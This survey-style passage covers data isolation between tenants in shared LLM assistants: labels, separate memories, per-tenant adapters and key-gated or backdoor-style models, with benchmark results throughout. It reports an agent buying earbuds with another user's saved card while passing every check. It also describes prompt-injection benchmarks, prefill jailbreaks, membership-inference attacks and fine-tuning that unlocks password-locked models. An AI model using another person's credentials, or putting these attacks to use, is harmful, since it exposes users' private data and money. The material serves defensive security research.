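| Step | Who may read the new data | Who may read the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| The agent opens the style guide | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| The agent opens the bid memo | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |

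The software allows an email to Ben, because Ben is in the final set, and blocks an email to Chen, however the agent words it. The label depends on what the model has read, so disguising the information doesn't help. Bob's trick with the date would therefore fail too, as long as the software checked the label when Alice sent the email and not only when the draft appeared on her screen.

But the system would also block a message asking Chen to lunch, because the model might have used the memo in writing it, and software has no precise way to tell whether it did. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), this is an open challenge, and for now a system has to assume that the restrictions on every input apply to the output. So as an agent works, its context becomes too restricted to be useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies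 the same problem with passing labels through language models.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the planner, the model that plans the agent's actions. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can tell a tool to send the contents to Ben without seeing them. If the task requires a summary, a second model without tools reads the variable and stores its summary in a new variable with the combined label. The planner's context stays open to all three lawyers, so the planner can still invite Chen to lunch.

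Sometimes the planner needs some information about the contents before it can choose its next action. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no, and an operator may decide that one bit is safe to release. The number of such replies needs a limit, because the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one of 1,024 possible ceilings.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 malicious goals that attackers pursue through text planted in the data. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test:

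| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. Label checks stopped every attack, whichever agent used them. They also cut the ordinary agent's average task success rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables raised it only to 50%. In most of the failures that the researchers inspected, the policy had worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against planted instructions has to prevent.

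FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with a weaker model. Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks. The protection should not depend on which model an operator uses, because ordinary software enforces the labels.

These figures are only indirect evidence about keeping tenants apart. The attackers in AgentDojo plant text for somebody else's agent to read. In this experiment, FIDES hid data only when it was untrustworthy, not when it was confidential. It also checked labels before tool calls but not before replies to the user. A shared assistant would need to check replies too, which Costa and colleagues say their design allows.

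The guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of confidential data but doesn't stop an observer from inferring something about that data from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent forwards a public brochure to Chen only if the ceiling is above $400 million. The brochure's label permits this, but Chen can learn something about the ceiling from receiving it. To prevent such inferences, a system would have to forbid almost every visible action once the agent had read anything confidential. Wutschitz and Köpf, who had earlier defined noninterference for language models, were among the researchers who judged this too restrictive for agents. The guarantee also doesn't cover response time.

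Later papers describe ways to make labels less obstructive. *APPA* (2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them and decide when to ask a person for approval. The paper also describes a method that tracks only the inputs estimated to have influenced an answer. This would let Ana's agent invite Chen to lunch, but the protection would depend on the accuracy of the estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. For rival law firms, a system that over-restricts is probably the better choice, since an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing.

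### What separation costs a team

Colleagues often need to combine what each of them knows, and separation clearly hinders this. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 265 invented workplace scenarios. In one group of scenarios, a hospital coordinator must decide where a patient should go next. A doctor knows whether the patient is stable, a physiotherapist knows whether the patient can walk, and a social worker knows whether there is help at home. Each person also holds information that the others should not see. The researchers designed every scenario so that the team could reach the right decision without revealing anything improper.

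The experiment compared a single agent that held every user's information with a set of separate agents, each of which held only one user's information and had to ask the others for the rest. All the agents had strict instructions to protect privacy. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the result for the single agent and then for the separate agents. The last column gives the share of facts meant to be hidden from a colleague that reached that colleague's agent at least once in three runs.

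| Model | Necessary facts gathered | Correct decisions | Hidden facts exposed by separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.7 → 67.5 | 83.3 → 71.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0 → 53.9 | 70.4 → 58.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6 → 69.4 | 76.3 → 41.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 → 53.9 | 73.7 → 59.3 | 13.4 |

Gupta and colleagues count every hidden fact as exposed in the single-agent design, because all the users talk to one agent that has access to every fact. Separate agents exposed far fewer, but still more than a tenth. They leaked because only the stored data was separated. The doctor's agent has all of the doctor's information in its context when it writes to the coordinator's agent, so the private information is again an in-context secret, and the agent has to select what to pass on.

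With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, details unrelated to the task appeared in the facts it gathered for the decision 0.2% of the time, while private details attached to a necessary fact appeared 35.7% of the time. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. If both facts were in one calendar entry, an access list for whole documents could not withhold only the reason.

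Most of this cost does not apply to two rival firms. Their agents never need information from each other, so an operator can separate them completely. Separation is harder within a firm, or in a deal where both sides use the same assistant to edit one contract.

### Shared memory without an attacker

Gupta and colleagues also tested giving the separate agents a shared memory in addition to their private ones. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts. But the proportion of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. The agents sent each other fewer improper messages, mainly because they now read the same information from the shared memory.

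A shared memory can also carry one user's definitions into another user's answers. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answered questions about hospital databases and saved its solutions for reuse. In one example, a user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months. Another user later asked how many patients there had been last year, meaning the calendar year, and the agent answered 2 when the right answer was 0. Nobody had attacked the system, and the first user's definition was reasonable for their own question.

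The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and tested each on up to three related requests from other users, with GPT-4o as the model. The convention changed the outcome in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% on a simulated Slack workspace. They chose conventions that would cause errors and requests that the agent otherwise handled correctly, so these rates measure how easily a habit spreads under favorable conditions, not how often one would spread in an ordinary office. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

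For tenants, this is a leak as well as a source of errors, as it would be if training on Firm A's contracts changed Firm B's drafts.

Yang, Li and colleagues then used a model to remove personal conventions from each record before the agent saved it. On Slack, where the records were conversations, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The database records included program code, and the model removed conventions from the text but left them in the code. Better software might find and delete a rounding rule, which is a single command, but a way of working can shape the whole program and so can't be removed by deleting one line.

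One alternative is to label each record with its owner. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompt named the user behind each preference and told the agent to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative. Agents still applied other users' preferences in some cases, for instance by using another user's naming rules in code.

Labels worked much better for passwords. When So and colleagues pooled 763 saved logins from 99 simulated users, the five notes retrieved for the agent included somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. The agents seldom used those logins. But when the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and didn't say whose it was, seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Writing the owner's name into an otherwise identical note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1.

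The difference may be that a login plainly belongs to one person, while someone else's preference can look like useful advice. Even for logins, the label had to name the correct owner and appear in the right place. When the note wrongly named the current user as the owner, misuse rose again to as many as 32 of 35 runs. In one run where the owner's name came at the end of the note, an agent ignored it, bought a pair of earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

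So and colleagues recommend labelling notes with their owners' names as a second layer behind access control, because a labelled password is still in the model's input. They tried 54 ways of writing, searching and retrieving notes from the pooled memory. Another user's login reached the prompt for 28.9% to 99.6% of the required apps, and only giving each user a separate store eliminated the exposure.

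## Experiments with separate adapters for each tenant

Separate stores keep Firm A's documents out of Firm B's context, but they don't affect what a model has learned in training. Firm A may want a model that drafts the way its partners do, or one that has learned from the results of its earlier bids. The operator has to train on the firm's files to provide this. It can keep what the model learns in a separate adapter for Firm A and load that adapter only for Firm A's requests.

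### Why the arithmetic separates tenants

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, write a weight matrix with a LoRA adapter as

W′ = W + AB

Here W is the frozen matrix, and A and B are the two thin matrices that LoRA trains. To avoid confusing the matrices with the firms, call the pair in Firm A's adapter A₁ and B₁, and the pair in Firm B's adapter A₂ and B₂. When Firm B sends a request, a layer that receives the input x computes

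W′x = Wx + A₂(B₂x)

The first term uses weights that every tenant shares, and the second uses only Firm B's. The operator can compute Wx for a batch of requests from different tenants and then add each tenant's correction separately, which is why adapters cost much less than private copies of the model.

Training produced A₂ and B₂ from the base weights, Firm B's files and some random numbers. If the ceiling in Firm A's memo had been $380 million instead of $410 million, A₁ and B₁ might have been different, but W, A₂ and B₂ would have been the same. The probability of every answer to Firm B would therefore also have been the same, so this design provides noninterference by construction.

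The argument holds only if the base stays frozen, or at least never learns from any tenant's files, because every tenant's answers depend on W. Some serving software adds an adapter to W to save time and subtracts it afterwards, and a failed subtraction would leave Firm A's training in the weights that Firm B uses next. The software also has to load the right adapter for each request, and the operator must not combine adapters across tenants. An average of the two firms' adapters contains what both adapters learned, even if it might be useful to a third firm.

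### A definition and a proof

Jayaraman and colleagues turned this argument into a formal system called PermLLM, short for "permissioned" language model. It works with security domains rather than tenants, so it also covers groups within one organisation. Let S_u be the set of domains that user u may access, and let W(S_u) be the weights that training on those domains changed. A response is "relevant" to S_u if the model generates it using W(S_u) and any weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if, for every user u, every response is relevant to S_u.

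The proof follows the data through the system:

1. During training, the software sends each domain's records only to the adapter assigned to it.
2. Each adapter therefore reflects its own domain, or its own group of domains, and no others.
3. When a request arrives, the surrounding system authenticates the user and looks up S_u, which the user can't see or change.
4. The model loads the adapter or adapters that match S_u, so the response is relevant.

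The final theorem is weaker than it sounds. Taken literally, it would still count a response as relevant if the model loaded Firm A's adapter along with Firm B's, because the model would have used the weights that Firm B is entitled to. Excluding Firm A's data requires both the second step, which the paper states as two lemmas, and the rule that the model loads only matching adapters. To find out whether a real service is isolated, an engineer would therefore need to check which records went into each adapter and which adapters the software loads.

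### What the audit scores measure

Jayaraman and colleagues also defined two scores for checking an implementation from the outside, which they applied to the prompt prefixes described earlier as well. The domain distinguishability index measures how well membership inference can tell the active domain's training records from another domain's. The utility gap index is the difference in answer quality between using the right adapter and the wrong one for a domain's questions. A higher value on either score is supposed to mean better access control.

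The experiments used adapters of rank 64 on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, trained on five public datasets. The table shows distinguishability as the lowest and highest average AUC among five membership inference attacks.

| Dataset | Domains | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions about weapons) | 3 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
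| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 4 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 10 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |

An auditor could nearly always tell which adapter was active, except on PubMedQA. There the researchers had created the domains by sorting similar articles into ten clusters, so the adapters differed less. Four of the five attacks on Llama scored 0.90 or less. Only the fifth, which compared the adapted model with the original base model, got close to 1.

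The utility gaps varied much more. On SimpleQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference differed by up to 0.50 between the right and wrong adapters. On PubMedQA, the gap was close to zero by every measure of quality. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 in exact matches is enough to conclude that access control is working. PubMedQA would not meet that threshold, even though its adapters were as separate as any of the others.

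Both scores measure how different the adapters are, so they measure isolation only indirectly. Two adapters can differ greatly even though one contains the other firm's secret. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 of Firm B's records with 1,000 of Firm A's, including a bid memo of Firm A's that somebody accidentally put in Firm B's training data. If the test separates all the other records perfectly and the memo scores like a typical record of Firm B's, the AUC is 1 − 0.5/1,000, or 0.9995. Firm B's adapter might be able to state the ceiling despite this almost perfect score.

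The scores can also be wrong in the other direction. An adapter that learned nothing from its training would score about 0.5 even though it would leak nothing. The distinguishability index is more useful for showing that a system doesn't separate tenants at all, as it showed for the prompt prefixes.

The claim that Firm B learns nothing about Firm A therefore rests on the proof. To test the proof's main premise more directly than these scores do, an engineer can replace Firm A's files with different ones, repeat the training with the same random numbers, and compare the two versions of Firm B's adapter. If training is exactly repeatable, the two versions should match bit for bit, and any difference means that Firm A's files affected Firm B's adapter.

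### Users who may read several domains

Two rival firms need only one adapter each, but a lawyer inside a firm may be cleared for several matters at once. Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways of serving such a user.

Activate trains one adapter per domain, switches on all the adapters the user is allowed to use, and averages their outputs inside the model. Merge also trains one adapter per domain, but combines the weights of the permitted ones into a new adapter before anyone sends a request. Union trains a new adapter for each combination of domains that some user can access, using the pooled records from those domains. In the earlier example of the ethical wall, Union would train one adapter for Ana and Ben on everything they may both read and another for Chen. This amounts to training on the bicliques described in the section on proofs.

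The table shows the utility gap in exact answers on Llama when each user had access to two domains. Jayaraman and colleagues did not calculate exact answers for PubMedQA.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Activate and Merge scored low because authorised users got worse answers, which narrowed the gap, and not because they leaked. Neither design uses an adapter that the user isn't cleared for, so the isolation is the same in all three columns. The adapters were trained separately, and they interfere when the model applies several at once. With Activate, Jayaraman and colleagues report a "catastrophic performance degradation" beyond two domains. Merge held up better than Activate as the number of domains grew but also declined steadily, while Union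 kept its advantage even beyond four.

Union takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of domains. Ten domains allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Each domain belongs to 2⁹ = 512 of them, so training every adapter would take about 512 times as much computation as training one per domain. If a client later demanded the deletion of a single document, the operator might have to retrain 512 adapters.

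The number of combinations of matters in use can't exceed the number of users, so a department of 40 lawyers needs at most 40 adapters, however many matters it handles. Keeping the adapters current may be harder, because each time a lawyer joins or leaves a matter, the firm may need a combination that nobody has trained yet. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their designs don't scale well beyond a handful of domains and don't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains.

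### The cost of learning alone

An adapter trained on only one tenant's data has less to learn from. On SimpleQA questions absent from the training data, a single Llama adapter trained on all ten domains gave the exact answer 17% of the time, compared with 2% for the separate adapters. The separate adapters got 55% right on the questions they had trained on. The large utility gap on SimpleQA must therefore come mostly from memorised answers, so it is poor evidence that the adapters had learned anything they could apply to a new question.

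The likely reason is that each SimpleQA adapter had only about 400 examples. On RCV1, which had 45,622 examples in four domains, the separate adapters did as well on new questions (18%) as the shared one (17%). A large law firm with decades of files would probably lose little by training an adapter only on its own data, but a small firm's adapter might memorise its documents without learning much from them.

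Other designs let tenants share some of what they learn. In NOESIS, Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues combine adapters for each domain with a common component trained under differential privacy. They tested it on programming tasks. This design limits leakage between tenants instead of ruling it out, and protecting a whole tenant under such a limit is difficult for the reasons given earlier. DOMBA, by Segal and colleagues, shares knowledge across access levels and also gives a weaker guarantee than strict isolation.

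Developers can also separate larger parts of the model than an adapter. In FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, each data owner trains an expert network alongside a frozen public model, and the operator can leave out any expert when serving a particular user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a removable module built into the model from its initial training, and compares it with a LoRA adapter. Larger modules can hold more knowledge, but the condition for isolation is the same as for adapters.

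### Choosing an adapter by subject

PermLLM loads whatever the user's permissions allow, regardless of the question. A firm with dozens of adapters would do better to load only the relevant one. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) does this. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a statistical model ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles their training data. The system then loads the highest-ranked adapter that the user is allowed to use.

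Fleshman and colleagues trained adapters on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. They gave the model the first half of a page from the training data and measured its perplexity on the second half.

| Base model | Best adapter, all available | Best adapter, right one withheld | Three best adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1,456 |
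| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 43.0 |

Predictions were far worse when the user had no access to the right adapter. The guarantee against leakage comes from leaving that adapter out of the computation, because a perplexity of 15 or 28 doesn't prove that nothing leaked. The last column supports what Jayaraman and colleagues found with Activate. The right adapter was among the three in at least 93% of cases, yet averaging it with two others worsened predictions about as much as withholding it, and much more on Gemma.

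When all the adapters were available, the system ranked the right one first 69–81% of the time. Its mistakes reduce quality but don't expose restricted data, because the permission check excludes forbidden adapters regardless of their ranking.

The component that ranks the adapters is a weak point, however, because Fleshman and colleagues fitted it on sample documents from every group. Suppose Firm B has one adapter for mergers and another for employment law. Firm A's samples help set the boundary between them, so they slightly affect which adapter answers Firm B. It is hard to see how anyone could extract a bid ceiling this way, but it violates noninterference and is the kind of leak that Tiwari and colleagues designed their modular model to avoid. Fitting a separate ranking component for each tenant would fix this, and should be practical because Fleshman and colleagues chose methods that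 take little compute to refit.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) stores each adapter with numerical representations of the documents it was trained on. The system selects adapters according to the user's permissions and how similar those documents are to the question, so it doesn't need a trained router. If it selects several adapters, it merges their responses, weighting each in proportion to that similarity. Lazier and colleagues report that this matches or exceeds the best existing methods of mixing adapters. If the search covers only permitted datasets, Firm A's documents don't affect which adapters are selected for Firm B.

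Separate adapters also make it easier to remove training data. If Firm A ends its contract, the operator can delete its adapter without affecting the other tenants. To remove one document, the operator retrains a single adapter. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning again on the whole collection. After they removed documents this way, Mistral's perplexity on them rose from 1.4 to 15.4.

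### Unlocking an adapter with a key

In the designs described so far, ordinary software decides which adapters a user may load. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system in which a small neural network, called a gating network, makes that decision. An authorised user's prompt begins with a secret key of 20 letters and digits, which the organisation's software converts into a single token. The gating network reads the model's internal state at that token and activates one adapter. A valid key selects a "revealing" adapter trained on the original data. Without a valid key, the request goes to a "defended" adapter, usually trained on a copy in which software has masked names, dates and other personal details.

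In the test most relevant to tenants, Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained three revealing adapters, each with its own key, on European court cases, Yelp reviews and Enron emails. An attacker received a list of candidate names and passages with a person's name removed, and chose the name to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows how often the attacker chose correctly with Llama 3.2 1B.

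| Source of the passage | Court key | Yelp key | Enron key | No valid key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 29.4% | 7.7% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 6.7% | 28.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Enron emails | 8.0% | 3.9% | 40.6% | 6.1% |

A tenant with the wrong key did much worse than one with the right key. The Yelp adapter never trained on a court case, so any success it had with court cases must come from clues in the passage, the base model's general knowledge or luck. The remaining 4–10% success with the wrong key therefore isn't evidence of a leak between adapters.

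The last column differs because the defended adapter was trained on masked versions of all three collections. A user without a key therefore gets answers from weights that private data has changed. In a separate test on the court cases, Shaaban and Elmahallawy used membership inference to try to detect which records had been in the training data. The AUC was 0.689 for the revealing adapter, 0.628 for an adapter trained on masked text, and 0.503, almost exactly chance, for one trained with differential privacy. Masking removes the names but leaves the rest of each document for the adapter to learn. An operator with rival tenants would do better to refuse requests without a valid key or serve them from the base model alone.

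A jailbreak or injected instruction placed after the key can't change which adapter the gate selects. The model processes text from left to right, so its state at the key's position can't depend on anything later in the prompt. Shaaban and Elmahallawy confirmed this with 3,922 test prompts. They then tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key unlocked the revealing adapter.

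That exhaustive test is stronger evidence than most attack tests provide, because it covers every token that could occupy the position. But it applies only to the tested gate. Replacing a stolen key can involve retraining the gate, and the operator would have to repeat the test after each retraining. Shaaban and Elmahallawy call the router "the single point of enforcement" and say that attackers who search its inputs adaptively, probe it over several turns or try to recover the key from the model's behaviour "remain to be studied".

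It is also unclear why this decision needs a neural network. A lookup table that matches each key to an adapter would make the same choice without training and be much easier to inspect. Shaaban and Elmahallawy present LOCKET as an addition to ordinary access control rather than a replacement, which is the safer way to use it.

### What an adapter reveals about its own training data

None of these designs stops an adapter from revealing its training data to anyone who is allowed to use it or has stolen it. An adapter has far fewer parameters than the base model, and Ran and colleagues note that some earlier experiments had led researchers to conclude that LoRA training data was safe from membership inference. They thought those experiments had overlooked that an attacker who has an adapter can usually also download the public model it was made for and compare the two.

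Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text x. The simplest version of the comparison is

score(x) = ℓ_base(x) − ℓ_tuned(x)

Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. A large fall in loss after fine-tuning is much better evidence. Suppose the base model has a loss of 3.0 on each of two memos, and the tuned model has a loss of 2.1 on the first and 2.7 on the second. The first memo is more likely to have been in the training data.

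Ran and colleagues applied this idea to several existing attacks and tested them on three models, each fine-tuned on 8,000 to 10,000 records. These are the best AUCs against Llama 2 7B after three passes through the training data:

| Training data | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

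These scores are well above chance but far from perfect. They rose as training continued, and after ten passes the best attacks scored close to 1.0. Three passes is probably more realistic, since further training made the models worse at predicting new text. But Fleshman and colleagues used ten passes for AdapterSwap. With the correct adapter, their models had a perplexity of 1.4 to 2.9 on the training documents. At 1.4, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 71%, so such an adapter has memorised much of its training text.

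Ran and colleagues found two ways to reduce the risk with little loss of performance. One is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. A rate of 95% lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 while performance remained fairly stable. The other is to adapt fewer of the model's matrices. Training only one type of matrix in each layer of Llama 2 reduced the AUC on news articles from 0.765 to 0.585, while perplexity on new articles rose only from 1.098 to 1.110. Differential privacy did not preserve the model's usefulness in their tests.

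All of these attacks require the adapter's weights, which Firm B doesn't have if it only sends requests to the service. The attacks matter if Firm A gives its adapter to a contractor, publishes it, or loses it in a break-in. The files are small enough to copy easily, since a LOCKET deployment with two adapters and a gate adds only about 66 megabytes to the base model. Revoking a key doesn't help once somebody has the file, because that person can run it on another machine and make as many attempts as they like.

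When users in one tenant have unequal rights, one user may be able to extract another's restricted data without stealing anything. Suppose Firm A trains a single adapter on all its files, including the bid memo, and gives the whole staff access. The adapter separates Firm A from Firm B, but Chen can question it even though the ethical wall bars him from the memo. Generated text alone can reveal training data. Using a valid key to generate text from a revealing adapter, Shaaban and Elmahallawy recovered 3 personal details from the training data in 500 attempts and 46 in 15,000. Without a valid key, they never recovered more than 3.

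Firm A therefore has to match its adapters to its security domains, even if the operator treats the whole firm as one tenant. It can leave the memo out of training and let the assistant retrieve it for Ana and Ben, or it can train one adapter for the deal team and another for everyone else.

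## Experiments with one shared model trained to treat tenants differently

A firm whose lawyers have 40 combinations of access rights may need 40 adapters, each trained only on the files its users may read. An operator can instead train one set of weights on all the files and use a signal to control how much the model reveals to each user. The operator then has one model to train and serve, and the model can combine what it has learned from every file.

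Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, argue that this design is also better than filtering a general model's output, because a filter blocks too much. A model with no information about who is asking may mix restricted and public material in every answer, so the filter has to block answers to questions the model could have answered from public knowledge alone.

Separate adapters keep Firm A's secret out of the weights that answer Firm B, but a shared model uses weights that contain the secret for every request, so we lose the proof that the tenants are isolated. Isolation instead depends on the model behaving as if it had never been trained on the secret whenever the signal is missing, and only experiments can show how well it does that.

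### A key that the user supplies

In SudoLM the user holds the signal, a string of ten random tokens that goes into the system prompt. Liu and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same question and teaches the model to favour one of them. For a restricted question x sent with the key λ, the preferred answer y₁ is a full reply and the rejected answer y₂ is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. Training minimises

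loss = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | λ, x) / f₀(y₁ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₂ | λ, x) / f₀(y₂ | λ, x)] )

Here f is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, f₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Security researchers call such a trained-in trigger a backdoor.

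The test whose data most resembled tenants' files used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Three Llama models first memorised all the answers, then learned to withhold the ones concerning 20 of these authors unless the key was present. With the key, the models' answers matched the reference text almost as well as before.

The F1 scores were 97 to 99 out of 100 despite many leaks, because permission was the positive decision and about 91% of the test requests deserved an answer. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of the 400 restricted questions that came without the key, or 17%. Llama 3 8B answered about 43 (11%) and Llama 2 13B about 5 (1%). In a second test, where the restricted subject was medicine, the corresponding rates were all below 1%. Medical questions are probably easier for a model to identify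 than questions about 20 particular authors, and questions about a tenant's secrets are more like the latter.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models always refused. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about 10⁵¹ possible keys, so nobody would find the right one by guessing. The test showed that the models had not learned to accept just any gibberish as a key. It did not include keys that were nearly right, prompts adapted to the models' replies, or further fine-tuning.

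Fine-tuning is the most worrying omission. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) consider any key made of ordinary input tokens inherently weak. They cite earlier experiments on "password-locked" models, in which fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovered locked capabilities without the password. A tenant who only sends prompts can't do this, but some operators let customers fine-tune the model they rent.

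The key is also awkward to manage. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access. If Ben leaves the deal team, he still knows the key, so the operator would have to train a new one into the model. Rival firms would need multiple keys, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

### A signal that the provider adds

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the user nothing that could be lost or stolen. The login system identifies the user, and a small language model then rewrites the question in a vocabulary that depends on the user's rights. The software randomly splits less common words into two halves, one for authorised users and one for everyone else. As the small model chooses each word, the software subtracts 10 from the score of every word in the wrong half, making them about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. The main model learns to answer questions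 written in the authorised vocabulary and to refuse restricted questions written in the other.

The differences in wording are slight. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which property is "essential" for two kinds of magnetism if the user is authorised, and which is "necessary" if the user is not. Copying an authorised user's wording doesn't help an attacker, because the provider rewrites every question.

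Saha and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions each from a legal forum, a medical consultation site and a trivia collection. Unauthorised users were to get refusals on law and medicine. The table shows the percentage of restricted questions that GPT-4o refused for them:

| Test questions | Instructions only | Fine-tuned on original questions | Fine-tuned on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
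| Medical, same source as training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 69.6 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Legal, same source as training | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 46.8 | 36.8 | 100 |

Rewriting made the refusals carry over to new kinds of question, but it also made the model less likely to answer authorised users, who got answers to only 84.8% of their LegalBench questions. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, did worse. Even with rewriting, it refused only 63.8% of the MedQA questions it should have refused.

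Saha and colleagues attacked each model by presenting the opening words of a genuine answer as the model's own interrupted reply and asking it to continue. This worked in about 0.5% of attempts on GPT-4o trained with rewriting, compared with 12–15% after ordinary fine-tuning. On GPT-4.1-mini, it still worked in 23–44% of attempts. When they repeated the attack on GPT-4o with the authorised vocabulary, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the signal. They did not design an attack against the rewriting itself.

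The restricted material was general knowledge of law and medicine, so the results don't show how well the method would hide a single memo. Rewriting would also inconvenience lawyers, who often need to ask about the exact wording of a clause.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues put the key in the model's structure instead of its input. Their key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges an attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) or a single neuron in one layer with its counterpart in another. The swaps can move about 5% of the weights. The weights keep their values, but the rearranged network computes something different.

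Rearranging a finished model would wreck it, so the researchers trained models from scratch in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned from public text in both arrangements. Only the keyed arrangement updated the movable weights, so the public arrangement learned to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, they froze that 95% and trained the movable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement and minimising

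private loss + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

The second term measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have drifted from what they were, and β sets how much drift matters.

In the test most like a tenant's files, a model with 180 million weights learned 400 invented biographies. With the key it recalled all of them exactly, and without the key it recalled none. The researchers then attacked it in three ways:

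- They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies for up to 100 passes. It never produced a correct answer from the other half, and did no better than a model that had never seen them.
- They applied part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of the swaps.
- They looked for the movable weights by size. They could pick them out with an F1 of about 54%, but this doesn't show which weight swaps with which.

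The fine-tuning result is much stronger than anything reported for a key in the prompt. It still isn't noninterference, because the public arrangement also uses the movable weights, whose values the private data has changed. Different biographies would produce different values and so at least slightly different public answers. Exact recall also misses a fact that has become more likely but is not yet the model's first choice.

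El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof and did not test a structured search for the key. Their largest model had only 650 million weights. They extended the method to three keys, but each higher level unlocked everything below it. That suits security clearances within an organisation, but two rival firms need keys that each unlock only one firm's side. The method also doesn't work for a model that an operator has already bought, because the key must be present from the start of training.

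### Steering the model's internal state

Other methods change the model's intermediate results while it answers, without changing its weights. The operator's software supplies the user's permissions, so the user has no key. These methods can also act on secrets in the context.

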